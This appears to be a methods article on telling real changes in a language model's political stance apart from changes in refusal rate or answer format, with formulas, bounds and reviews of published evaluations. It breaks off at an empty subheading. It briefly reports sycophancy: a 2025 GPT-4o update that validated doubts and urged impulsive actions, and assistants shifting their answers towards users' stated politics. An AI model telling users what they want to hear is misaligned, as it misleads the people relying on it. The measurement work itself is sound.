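# Telling a change of view from a change of answer format in language model evaluations

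## How a stance score is produced, and how it can move when the view has not

A stance score is a number that summarises which side a language model takes on a disputed question, such as whether a country should reduce immigration. Political scientists use these scores to look for partisan leanings in chatbots, and some developers publish similar measurements of their own models. People often use the scores to compare an older and a newer version of a model by asking both the same questions. A change in the score can mean that the model's politics have changed, but the score will also move if the newer version declines less often, adds more caveats or puts its conclusion in a different place, and it is not possible to tell from the score alone which of these happened.

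A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from very large collections of text. It is then good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which such a model is likely to follow with a question about the capital of Germany. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers usually start with questions paired with good answers, then move to preference training, in which people or a scoring program compare several answers and the training makes the favoured kind more likely. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints,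 which researchers can question like finished models.

A model can give different answers to the same question. At each step, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software draws one of them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Answers hardly vary when the temperature is near zero, but at higher values they may differ in wording, length and even the side they take. One answer is therefore weak evidence, so a score is normally based on many answers.

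### Question, answer, label, aggregate

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traced how models' positions on eleven topics, including immigration, shift during fine-tuning. It used the same four steps that produce nearly every stance score, and these steps can also be applied to the question "Should immigration be reduced?"

An evaluator first chooses how to ask. The format may be a forced choice between yes and no, a rating from 0 to 100, an open-ended question, or a task in which the position would show, such as choosing which of two campaigns to help. Bhatia and colleagues used fifty open-ended questions per topic. The choice of format can affect the result. According to Timoneda's summary of Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), most models lean left on questionnaires but vote like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. The question can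 also change between tests of two versions of a model. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question when they tested models fresh from pre-training, because those models might otherwise not answer at all. This was sensible, but it made the "before" question slightly different from the "after" question. With a commercial chatbot, the evaluator may not be able to see such a difference, because the developer can rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and the filters while the user's words stay the same.

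The model then answers. Bhatia and colleagues drew five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7, each limited to 256 tokens. An answer's format is everything about it other than its position, including wording, length, hedging, declining to answer, and the choice of an option letter. Format can change a great deal from one version to the next. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. On questions about prime numbers, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. The March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" before reasoning, so its answer could be marked wrong even when it went on to conclude correctly that 17077 is prime. The June version reasoned first and ended with "Yes". On another task, that version's longer reasoning sometimes hit the length limit before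 a final answer appeared. A stance evaluation with a 256-token limit could likewise cut off an answer before it states a position, if a newer version opens with three paragraphs of background on immigration.

Each answer must then be labelled. With thousands of answers, this is usually done by a judge, a second language model that assigns a label or a score. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o label each answer as support, neutral or oppose, and two of the researchers checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 92% of them. It must also be clear what "support" refers to. Their judge rates support for *immigration*, so a "yes" to closing the borders counts as "oppose"; for "Should immigration be reduced?" it is simpler to let "support" mean support for the reduction. Their neutral label also includes answers that avoid a stance, whereas the judge in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) has a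 separate label for refusals. That judge also uses a scale from 1 to 5, on which an answer scores 2 or 4 when about three-quarters of it highlights one side. On such a scale, an added paragraph of counterargument can lower a 5 to a 4 even if the final recommendation is word for word the same. Even if the judge stays the same between two evaluations, it can treat the model versions differently because it misreads the style of one of them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) guards against the quirks of any one judge by taking the median of three, none of which has any indication of which model wrote the answer.

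To turn the labels into a number, Bhatia and colleagues average the probability that the judge gives to each label, first over the five answers to a question and then over all questions on the topic. If *v*(support) is that average for the support label, their "drift magnitude" is the later *v*(support) minus the earlier one, and likewise for the other two labels. The evaluator must also decide whether to leave out answers that take no position, count them as neutral, or ask again. *Framing the Narrative* describes asking again up to five times before dropping a prompt. A model that declines half the time, independently on each attempt, would then lose only one prompt in 64. Its stance score would cover almost as many prompts as that of a newer version that never declined. The refusal rates reported in the paper would still differ, because they come from the first attempt.

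### View, stance and format

A stance is the position expressed in one answer, such as support for reducing immigration. A view is the position a model keeps across different ways of asking the same question. Other researchers use different terms for nearly the same distinction. Bhatia and colleagues write about latent "values" that are expressed in stances, while Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write about beliefs and measure them through stated answers and actions.

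Defining a view by what stays fixed is useful because a single answer depends on both the model's position and the format of the question, and one answer cannot show how much each contributed. The yes-or-no format may fully explain a model's support for a reduction if the support appears only there, but not if the model also supports it when writing freely and when drafting a policy memo. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the stances of nine models on 24 issues under a direct question with their stances under four other ways of asking, one of which was to change the language. In 98 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, a little under half, at least one alternative produced a different stance. Only o3-mini was neutral on the Kashmir dispute when asked directly, and it was not neutral under any of the four alternatives. An evaluator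 who had asked only the direct question would have recorded a neutral view, although the model was neutral only in that format.

A model may have no view on a question in this sense, and researchers disagree about how often models have stable views. The definition concerns only a pattern in outputs, which a mechanism without inner experience could produce as well as a conscious mind could, so it leaves open whether a model has such experience. Geng and colleagues add in a footnote that what a system states and does need not match whatever it holds internally, and that psychologists have long known the same of people.

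### One hundred answers before and after

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 answers to "Should immigration be reduced?" before a round of training and 100 after it. Before training, 40 answers support a reduction, 20 oppose it and 40 are neutral. After training, the counts are 60, 30 and 10. The table compares this invented case with a second one that has the same starting counts but different final counts.

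| | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Support, share of all answers | Support, share of answers that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 66.7% |
| After training, first case | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 66.7% |
| After training, second case | 40 | 5 | 55 | 40% | 88.9% |

In the first case, the share of answers supporting a reduction in immigration rises from 40% to 60%, and the share opposing it rises from 20% to 30%. Among the answers that take a side, two-thirds support the reduction both before (40 of 60) and after (60 of 90). If the neutral answers were refusals, the score moved only because the model declined less often. The constant two-thirds does not prove that the view stayed the same, since a model may decline precisely where it would have leaned the other way, but it removes the reason for thinking that the view changed. If the 40 neutral answers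 instead said that immigration should stay at its present level, they expressed a position, and the fall from 40 to 10 is a change of position too.

In the second case, the opposite happens. The support share is 40% both before and after, but among the answers that take a side, opposition has fallen and eight in nine now support the reduction. The support share doesn't show this shift because fifteen additional refusals have replaced the lost opposing answers.

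Timoneda found a similar case in two releases of Grok, xAI's assistant. Scripted users revealed their politics in conversation and then asked whether abortion should be legal, and judges scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). With refusals scored at 5, the averages differed little, at 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3. Among replies that took a position, however, strongly liberal users received an average of 9.2 from Grok 3 but between 3.9 and 4.7 from Grok 4.3, depending on how often they had pressed for an answer. Strongly conservative users still got replies near the anti-abortion end. The comparison has weaknesses, since a single judge model scored it, the earlier conversations predate the preregistered study, and some groups of users received very few answers with a position. Even so, the change among liberal users is large enough that it is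 hard to attribute to noise. Timoneda also points out that an average near the midpoint reveals little, because a system can score 5 by refusing everyone, by giving everyone the same balanced answer, or by telling liberals and conservatives what each would like to hear.

### Where the comparisons are made, and what a wrong reading costs

The most public comparisons are between successive releases, like the two Groks. Such releases are also frequent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Outsiders who compare releases generally do not know what else changed between them. For opinion surveys, Chen and colleagues mainly measured the response rate, the share of questions that the model answered directly. They could therefore report that GPT-4 had become less willing to give opinions, without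 implying that the opinions themselves had changed.

Researchers who control the training can save checkpoints and see when a shift begins. Bhatia and colleagues saved one every 100 or 500 steps. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral label on immigration rose by 0.38, most of it very early. They describe the model as learning to adopt a neutral stance, which counts as value drift because they define a value as an average of labels. But they explain the shift by GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral answers in the style of a refusal. A model that has picked up the habit of declining has changed its answer format, and it might still take its old side if someone asked in a way that left less room to decline. There is also reason to suspect a change of format after preference training, because in the two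 standard datasets they examined, the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in verbosity, tone or writing style, and much less in stance.

Other studies compare a model only before and after fine-tuning. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that a measure of even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. It also reports that refusals fell from 4% to 0% and that the share of answers volunteering opposing perspectives rose from 39% to 43%. The paper treats volunteering those perspectives as largely a stylistic choice of whoever trains the model. These two changes show that the answer format moved a little, but a four-point fall in refusals can hardly account for all of a sixteen-point gain in even-handedness.

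A comparison can also be made within a single conversation, with no change to the model's weights. Geng and colleagues asked models the same questions before and after a debate or a long stretch of reading. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases, though the only difference was the added text in its context. Such a shift may end with the conversation, whereas one produced by fine-tuning carries over to every new conversation.

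Mistaking a change of format for a change of values can lead developers to fix the wrong problem. If a chatbot's measured support for cutting immigration rises only because it declines to answer less often, a developer who responds by adding pro-immigration examples to the training data will bias the model in favour of immigration. The reverse mistake, treating a change of values as a change of format, can lead a developer to release a worse model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had sensed that something was off, but by OpenAI's account some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they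 want to hear. Sycophancy is not a view on any particular question, so the case does not exactly fit the definition above, but the positions expressed in the model's replies had changed. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

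## Whether the model answers and what it says when it does

In the first of the two invented cases above, measured support for reducing immigration rose by twenty points because the model declined less often. A little algebra separates the part of such a change that comes from declining from the part that comes from the answers. Let *e* be the engagement rate, the share of answers in which the model takes a position. Let *s* be the average stance in those answers, and *m* the score that the evaluator gives to a refusal, which on a scale from 0 to 10 is usually 5. The average over all answers is then

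*M* = *e*·*s* + (1 − *e*)·*m*

Subtracting *m* from both sides gives *M* − *m* = *e*·(*s* − *m*), which is a product of two numbers. When both numbers in a product change, the total change is the average of the first times the change in the second, plus the average of the second times the change in the first. So if *m* stays fixed,

Δ*M* = (average *e*)·Δ*s* + (average *s* − *m*)·Δ*e*

where Δ stands for the later value minus the earlier one, and each average is over the two versions of the model. The first term is the contribution of stance and the second is the contribution of engagement.

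Suppose a model's stance stays at 7, refusals count as 5, and engagement falls from 0.9 to 0.3. *M* then falls from 6.8 to 5.6. The first term is zero because *s* did not change, and the second is 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2. Someone who saw only the two averages would think the model had moved more than a point towards the centre. If the stance had stayed at 3, the same drop in engagement would have raised *M* from 3.2 to 4.4. More frequent refusal pulls the average towards *m* from either side, but has no effect on a model whose stance averages 5.

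The first term can cause the opposite mistake. If a model takes a position in only one answer out of ten, its stance can change from 7 to 3 while *M* falls by just 0.4.

### Six assistants and 7,500 conversations

Timoneda measured engagement and stance separately in six assistants: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A plan registered in July 2026 fixed the systems, scripts and scoring rules before data collection. Two amendments followed before the main analysis, and one raised the number of conversations for each combination of system, topic and user from 3 to 50.

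The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza, the last included as a question with nothing at stake. In one set of conversations, a scripted user first revealed a randomly assigned position over seven messages. For abortion, the user had one of five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked the question ("So should abortion be legal?") and pressed twice for a direct answer. In another set, the user asked without revealing anything first. Each conversation had three scored replies, so the 7,500 conversations produced 22,500 answers.

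Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first decided whether each answer took a position, meaning that the assistant presented a view as its own. "I think both sides have real merit" counted as a position, while a list of each side's arguments with no endorsement counted as a refusal. A third label covered answers that stated one side as fact, as most answers on climate change did. Only answers labeled as a position or a stated fact received a stance score from 0 to 10. The judges agreed on the label for 93.9% of answers, and Timoneda excluded the others from the stance analysis. Because both judges were also among the systems tested, Timoneda repeated the estimates using each judge alone, and the main results held.

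The check against a human coder is more limited. Timoneda hand-scored 700 answers about abortion from a pilot with an earlier GPT release. The judges classified 527 of them as refusals and disagreed about another 28, which left 145 scores to compare. The judges' average was within one point of the human score for 78% of those answers, and the correlation was 0.74. The pilot model never argued for restricting abortion, so the check covers only the upper half of the scale.

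The 555 answers that the judges set aside also bear on the choice of *m*. The human coder gave 347 a 5, 203 a 6 and 5 a 7, for an average of almost 5.4. A reader can evidently find a slight lean in an answer that takes no position, so a fixed 5 is an approximation. If a newer version's refusals lean differently from the older version's, the formula must use the average *m* in place of *m* and add a third term, (1 − average *e*)·Δ*m*, which matters most for a model that refuses often.

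The table gives the abortion results. The stance slope is the change in stance for each of the four steps from a strongly conservative to a strongly liberal user, so a positive slope means the assistant moves towards the user's side. The refusal slope is the change per step in the share of refusals.

| System | Share refused | Answers behind the stance slope | Stance slope | Stance slope, refusals as 5 | Worst-case bounds on the slope | Refusal slope |
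|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 649 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.32 to 1.08 | −0.03 |
| Claude | 92% | 65 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.55 to 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Grok | 85% | 122 | 0.73 | 0.15 | −2.27 to 2.56 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 178 | 1.53 | 0.36 | −2.04 to 2.76 | −0.03 |
| Mistral | 78% | 135 | 0.43 | 0.20 | −2.17 to 2.57 | −0.06 |
| Gemma | 100% | 0 | none | none | −3.00 to 3.00 | none |

GPT answered nearly every user, and its average answer rose from 4.82 for strong conservatives to 8.40 for strong liberals. Gemma refused all 900 times. Claude took a position in 48 of 139 responses to strongly conservative users and refused 97% of the time with everyone else. When DeepSeek answered, its answers ranged from 0.09 to 8.21 depending on the user. Counting refusals as 5 reduces DeepSeek's slope by three-quarters. It also removes nearly all of Claude's slope and nearly any sign that Claude treated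 strongly conservative users differently.

On climate change, counting refusals as 5 exaggerated how much Gemma responded to the user. Gemma stated the scientific consensus whenever it took a position, but it took one in only slightly more than half of its answers to sceptical users, compared with at least 96% for the others. Its stance slope was 0.20 among answers that took a position and 0.69 with refusals counted as 5. Its stance was otherwise close to 10, so scoring a refusal as 5 lowered it by nearly five points, and the refusals went to the sceptics. The increase in slope came from answers that took no position, but anyone reading only the second slope would think that Gemma told sceptics something much closer to what they believed.

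Engagement also depends heavily on the topic and on whether the script includes follow-up questions. All six systems followed the user's taste in pizza, which Timoneda takes as evidence that they can accommodate users when nothing is at stake and that their restraint on politics is a policy. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek took a position in 19% of its answers to the first question and in 95% and 97% of its answers to the two follow-ups. A "before" test with no follow-up and an "after" test with one would therefore show a large rise in engagement even if the model had not changed.

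An assistant may also refuse the direct question after its earlier replies have shown a lean. In an exploratory analysis outside the registered plan, Timoneda had the judges score the replies given while users were still describing their views, before the abortion question. DeepSeek's replies to the user's last statement averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, although it then refused about three-quarters of the direct questions.

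### Two releases of Grok

Comparing Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 shows what the formula can add. With refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. Each release gave 150 answers to each kind of user.

| User | Grok 3: share with a position | Grok 3: average stance (answers) | Grok 4.3: share with a position | Grok 4.3: average stance (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 (34) | 29% | 4.41 (44) |
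| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 (44) | 15% | 5.05 (22) |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 (10) |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 (20) | 33% | 3.58 (50) |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 (2) | 16% | 0.83 (24) |

Across all rows, Grok 3 took a position in 100 of 750 answers and Grok 4.3 in 150 of 750, so *e* rose from 0.13 to 0.20. The average stance in those answers fell from 5.74 to 3.58. By the formula, stance accounts for −0.36 of the change in *M* and engagement for −0.02. The fall of more than two points in stance lowered the overall average by about a third of a point because only about one in six answers across the two models took a position.

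Even the two-point fall is partly due to a change in which users received answers with a position. Liberal users received 78 of Grok 3's 100 such answers but only 66 of Grok 4.3's 150. If Grok 4.3 had kept its own average stance for each kind of user but divided its answers among them as Grok 3 did, its overall average would have been 4.45. By this estimate, about 1.3 points of the fall come from what Grok said to each group, and the other 0.9 from how its answers were divided among the groups.

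This table shares the weaknesses mentioned earlier. GPT-5.5 was the only judge, and the Grok 3 answers come from a February 2026 archive that the registered plan does not cover. Timoneda adds that nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended the change, and that Grok 3 is no longer available for a repeat test. The archive also has no users without a stated identity. The row for strongly conservative users has only two Grok 3 answers, too few to establish how that release treated them, whereas the row for strongly liberal users has 34 answers on one side and 44 on the other.

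### Why leaving out the refusals is no cure

Dropping the refusals and comparing *s* between versions can mislead. Suppose a model answers ten questions on immigration. On five about legal migration its stance scores 8, and on five about border enforcement it scores 4, so *s* is 6. A newer version gives the same answers on legal migration but declines to discuss enforcement. Its *s* rises to 8, although no answer has moved towards a different position. Counting the refusals as 5 would have given 6.5, which is also wrong but by less.

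Refusals create a selection problem because the remaining answers are not a random sample of those the model might have given. A newer version is likely to decline on particular topics or with particular users, often because its developer trained it to, and its stance may have been unusual in those cases. Evaluators can deal with this in several ways, some of which require stronger assumptions than others.

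**Comparing only the questions both versions answered.** The evaluator keeps the questions on which both versions took a position and averages the differences in stance. In the example, that leaves the five questions on legal migration and gives a difference of zero, which is correct. The method is easy to explain and should probably come first in any comparison. But it leaves out the other five questions, on border enforcement, where refusals may hide a change in the model's position.

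Repeated sampling complicates the matching. If the older version answered a question in all five samples and the newer one in only one, the question counts as answered by both, although the newer version's single answer may be unrepresentative. The evaluator should at least report how many times each version answered each matched question.

In the Grok comparison, this method removes the undecided users, whom Grok 3 never answered. With equal weight on the remaining four groups, the average stance falls by about 0.6, less than half of the 1.3 above. The two figures differ because the average for strong liberals fell by almost five points while both conservative averages rose. The size of the overall shift depends on the weights, so it is better to publish the results for each group.

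**Worst-case bounds.** The evaluator can bound what the average would have been if the model had answered everything by giving every refusal the lowest score on the scale, then the highest. Take the earlier model, whose stance stays at 7 while its engagement falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and suppose it gave 100 responses each time. Before the change, the 90 real answers contribute 6.3 to the average and the 10 refusals add between 0 and 1, so the full average lies between 6.3 and 7.3. Afterwards, the 30 real answers contribute 2.1 and the 70 refusals add between 0 and 7, so the full average lies between 2.1 and 9.1. The change in the full average therefore lies between 2.1 − 7.3 = −5.2 and 9.1 − 6.3 = 2.8.

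These bounds assume that each refusal has an underlying score on the scale, but nothing about why the model refused, so they are wide. For a change in an average, the width is the length of the scale times the sum of the two refusal rates, here 10 × (0.1 + 0.7) = 8. The bounds are therefore consistent with a large shift in either direction or no shift.

Timoneda applied the same idea to the slopes in the abortion table. GPT's slope of 0.79 has bounds of 0.32 to 1.08, so its answers would still tend to move with the user whatever the missing answers were. Claude's slope of 0.30 has bounds of −2.55 to 2.59. With five equally common identities and a scale of 0 to 10, any slope must lie between −3 and 3, and those are the bounds for Gemma, which never answered. Claude's 65 answers thus narrow the range very little. Its slope is still statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12, but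 that error covers only the noise among the answers Claude gave and leaves out the much larger uncertainty about the ones it withheld.

The bounds can be useful even when a model refuses often. DeepSeek refused 35% of the time on Catalan independence, but its slope there was 2.25, steep enough that the bounds of 0.69 to 2.44 exclude zero.

**Lee bounds.** The economist David Lee published this method in 2009 for studies of training and wages, where researchers see wages only for people who have jobs. It gives narrower bounds but requires one assumption, called monotonicity, which is that going from one condition to the other can add answers but never remove any. For two versions of a model, this means that the newer version would take a position in every conversation where the older one would, and in some others.

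Suppose an evaluator runs ten conversations with each version. The older one takes a position in six, with an average stance of 4. The newer one takes a position in nine, with scores of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and an average of 6. Under monotonicity, six of those nine answers belong to the kind of conversation that both versions would answer and three are extra, but the evaluator can't tell which three. Removing the three highest scores leaves an average of 4.5, and removing the three lowest leaves 7.5. For conversations that both versions would answer, the change in stance therefore lies between 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 and 7.5 − 4 = 3.5. Worst-case bounds on the same data would run from −1 to 4, so the conclusion that stance went up depends on monotonicity, and it applies only to this group of conversations.

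Timoneda used the method to compare the answers about abortion that strongly liberal and strongly conservative users got. A positive difference means each side got answers closer to its own view. The registered plan did not include this analysis.

| System | Share with a position, liberal and conservative users | Share of the larger group trimmed | Lee bounds on the difference | Worst-case bounds |
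|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 90% and 76% | 15% | 3.53 to 3.66 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
| DeepSeek | 26% and 16% | 40% | 7.77 to 8.39 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
| Grok | 24% and 14% | 42% | 3.32 to 4.61 | −7.67 to 8.58 |
| Mistral | 31% and 9% | 70% | 1.15 to 2.19 | −7.11 to 8.88 |
| Claude | 5% and 35% | 86% | −0.43 to 4.57 | −7.95 to 8.13 |

For DeepSeek and Grok, the range narrows from nearly every possible value to a clear difference in the user's favour. Mistral's result is less certain because its 95% confidence interval starts at 0.02. Claude answered conservatives about seven times as often as liberals, which is a firmer finding than any difference in what it said. Its bounds still include zero because that gap meant trimming most of the answers to conservatives.

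Lee's bounds apply only to conversations that the system would answer under either identity, which make up at most 14% of conversations for Grok and at most 5% for Claude. They do not cover what the assistant might have said in the rest.

Monotonicity is difficult to check. Different answer rates suggest which direction it might run, but a model could answer more often overall and still refuse in some conversations where it used to answer. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the share of answers with a position rose for strong liberals and for conservatives but fell by half for moderate liberals, so the assumption cannot hold in a single direction for all users, and an evaluator would have to apply it to each group separately. The assumption is also slightly odd for a model that samples its answers randomly, since the same conversation may produce an answer on one draw and a refusal on the next.

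### How OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals and hedging

Developers face the same choice about refusals in their own evaluations. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, rates each answer on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and declining a political question without a valid reason. It then gives an overall score between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

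Unjustified refusals and personal opinions both count against the model. If a newer version replaced its opinions with unjustified refusals, one kind of bias would go down and another would go up, so the overall score might hardly change. Hedging has no category of its own, but an answer that adds a fair account of the other side should score better on coverage. The score also doesn't measure political direction, so a model could switch from volunteering liberal opinions to conservative ones and keep the same score.

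OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. That drop alone could reflect fewer opinions, fairer coverage or fewer refusals. But OpenAI also scored the five kinds of bias separately. GPT-5 did better on all of them, and refusals were rare in every model, so GPT-5 probably didn't lower its score by refusing where earlier models gave opinions. Anyone using this test to compare releases needs those separate scores.

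Evaluators who borrow the rubric may leave out the refusal category. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) drew on it for four yes-or-no flags, which cover one-sided conclusions, loaded framing, omitted arguments and moral prescriptions, but not refusals. Their main measure is the shift in a stance score on a scale from −10 to 10, so a model that stopped taking sides could look like one that had moved to the centre.

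Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports refusals separately from the main score. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for help from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses for even-handedness (whether the two are similarly helpful), acknowledgement of opposing perspectives, and refusals, and Anthropic publishes a percentage for each.

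The separate percentages are useful when two models differ mainly in format. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on even-handedness, refused 5% of the time and acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46% of responses. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 94%, 3% and 35%. A single score that rewarded caveats would have given the two models very different results, although they were almost equally balanced between the two political sides.

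Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the public repository for the test, gives the grading rules. The refusal grade measures how far a response carries out the request, ignoring caveats, warnings and apologies. Hedging is graded from 1, a direct and confident argument, to 5, a response so qualified that its position is hard to make out. The grader assigns a probability to each number, and the response counts as hedged if the probabilities of 4 and 5 add up to at least 0.5. A response can therefore become much more cautious without affecting the published percentage if it stays under the threshold, while even a tiny change counts if it crosses the threshold. The percentage of hedged responses depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In a check of the graders, Anthropic lowered it to 0.1 to bring Claude's hedging grades into line with GPT-5's.

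Even-handedness also depends partly on engagement. The grader picks one of three options (the first response is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful), and it could reasonably pick the third for two refusals. A model that declined everything might then look perfectly even-handed, and only the separate refusal rate would reveal the problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a related problem. When GPT-5 did the grading, it sometimes called a pair even-handed although one response had only observed that the issue was complex and had not engaged with the request. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The disagreement was largest for Llama 4, which also had the highest refusal rate in the main test, at 9%.

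Anthropic averages the refusal rate over the two sides of each pair, so 5% could mean 5% for both sides or 10% for one and none for the other. A release that began refusing only conservative requests could keep the same rate. An outside evaluator can use the published prompts and grading rules to compute a separate rate for each side. But the test uses one response to one short prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model treats users differently once it has learned their politics. To measure this, Timoneda proposes that developers report four things for each topic at every release: the share of users who get an answer, how that share varies with the user's politics, how the stance varies with it, and what the refusals convey.

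## What labels such as support, neutral and oppose leave out

Splitting a score into engagement and stance works only if the evaluator knows which answers take a position, and a three-way label often doesn't record that. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, for example, the neutral label also covers answers that avoid a stance, so a considered middle position and a polite refusal get the same label. At least six kinds of answer to "Should immigration be reduced?" can be labelled neutral.

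| Kind of answer | Invented example | What could turn it into support or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced view | "Today's level is about right." | A new position |
| Refusal | "People disagree about this, and I'd rather not take a side." | The model declines less often |
| Lack of information | "That depends on the country, and you haven't named one." | A more specific question |
| Indifference | "Either policy would be fine." | A forced choice, which the model would settle more or less at random |
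| Off-topic answer | "Immigration law has changed many times since 1900." | A clearer question or a higher length limit |
| Heavily hedged position | "There may be something to be said for slightly lower numbers, though it's hard to be sure." | Fewer caveats, or a judge that tolerates more of them |

The first row is the only one in which a move to support or opposition clearly requires a change of position. In the other five, the neutral count can fall because the model, the question or the judge has changed in some other way.

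### Scoring direction, strength, certainty and refusal separately

A fuller scheme has the judge answer several questions about each response. Does it take a position? If not, did the model decline, lack information or talk about something else? If it does take a position, which side does it favor, how large a change does it recommend, and how sure does it sound? The next table shows five invented answers scored this way, with strength (the size of the recommended change) and certainty rated from 1 to 3.

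| Answer | Takes a position | Direction | Strength | Certainty | Three-way label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "End immigration now." | Yes | Reduce | 3 | 3 | Support |
| "A small cut would certainly help." | Yes | Reduce | 1 | 3 | Support |
| "A complete halt might prove to be the right policy." | Yes | Reduce | 3 | 1 | Support |
| "Today's level is about right." | Yes | Keep | – | 2 | Neutral |
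| "I'd rather not take a side." | No, declined | – | – | – | Neutral |

A model that goes from "End immigration now" to "A small cut would certainly help" has changed its position. If it goes instead to "A complete halt might prove to be the right policy", it recommends the same policy with less confidence. The three-way label misses both changes, and a single scale from 1 to 5 might show the same drop for each. Where the refusal has a dash, the data should be left blank, because a zero or a midpoint would bring back the distortion from scoring refusals as 5.

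Separate scores for strength and certainty still need checking, because a cautious tone may lead a judge to lower both. An evaluator can change only the hedges in a sample of answers and see whether only the certainty score changes.

Support and oppose labels are also unclear unless the topic specifies what is being supported or opposed. One of the eleven topics in the study by Bhatia and colleagues is "family and relationship values". In a later experiment, they trained models to prefer answers that defend traditional family structures, which they code as the opposing side. Yet with one training method, a Qwen model's support score on this topic rose by 0.21 and its oppose score by only 0.05. This is probably because praise for traditional marriage supports family values in the ordinary sense of the phrase, and the judge had only that phrase to define the topic.

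### Neutral answers after training on WildChat

Bhatia and colleagues drew their 550 questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries, after removing prompts that did not depend on values. For each of the three labels, they calculate drift magnitude by subtracting the label's earlier average probability from its later one.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the three drifts add up to zero, apart from rounding. A drift of 0.07 towards support could mean that seven answers in a hundred switched to support, or that GPT-4o gave support a slightly higher probability across many answers. The choice of judge made little difference, as Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-4o on 93.4% of 25,000 labels, but two judges can agree that an answer is neutral without identifying which kind of neutral it is.

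Neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38 when the model was trained on WildChat, and nearly all of that rise came in the first 9% of training. When the researchers trained the same starting model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutral answers rose by 0.01 and supportive answers by 0.15. The training data differed in the same way. GPT-4o labelled 72.3% of the sampled WildChat conversations on the test topics neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive.

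They then sorted 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusal-style and 38% balanced. Refusals would make up about 45% of all the WildChat conversations sampled on these topics. The two categories cover all 500 conversations, so plain factual answers must have gone into one or the other. Some of the balanced answers may be lists of arguments that endorse neither side, which Timoneda would count as refusals.

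Preference training lowered the neutral score again. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO on UltraFeedback, a standard collection of such pairs, support on abortion rose by 0.07 and opposition by 0.06, while neutral fell by 0.13. The gap between support and opposition changed by only 0.01, about what one would expect from a model that declines less often but has no new leaning.

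Equal gains in support and opposition can still change the balance between them. If support had started at 0.20 and opposition at 0.05, support's share of the answers that take a side would have fallen from 80% to 71%. Reports of drift therefore need to include the starting levels.

The results for immigration are harder to explain by declining alone. DPO raised opposition by 0.10 and support by 0.02. With the same preference data, SimPO, a related method that makes no comparison with the starting model, raised support by 0.18 and lowered opposition by 0.01. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference training as minimal, and these shifts are small compared with 0.38. But the balance shifted 0.08 towards opposition under DPO and 0.19 towards support under SimPO, so the choice of method affected which side gained when neutral answers became less common.

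#### A neutral value or a habit of answering

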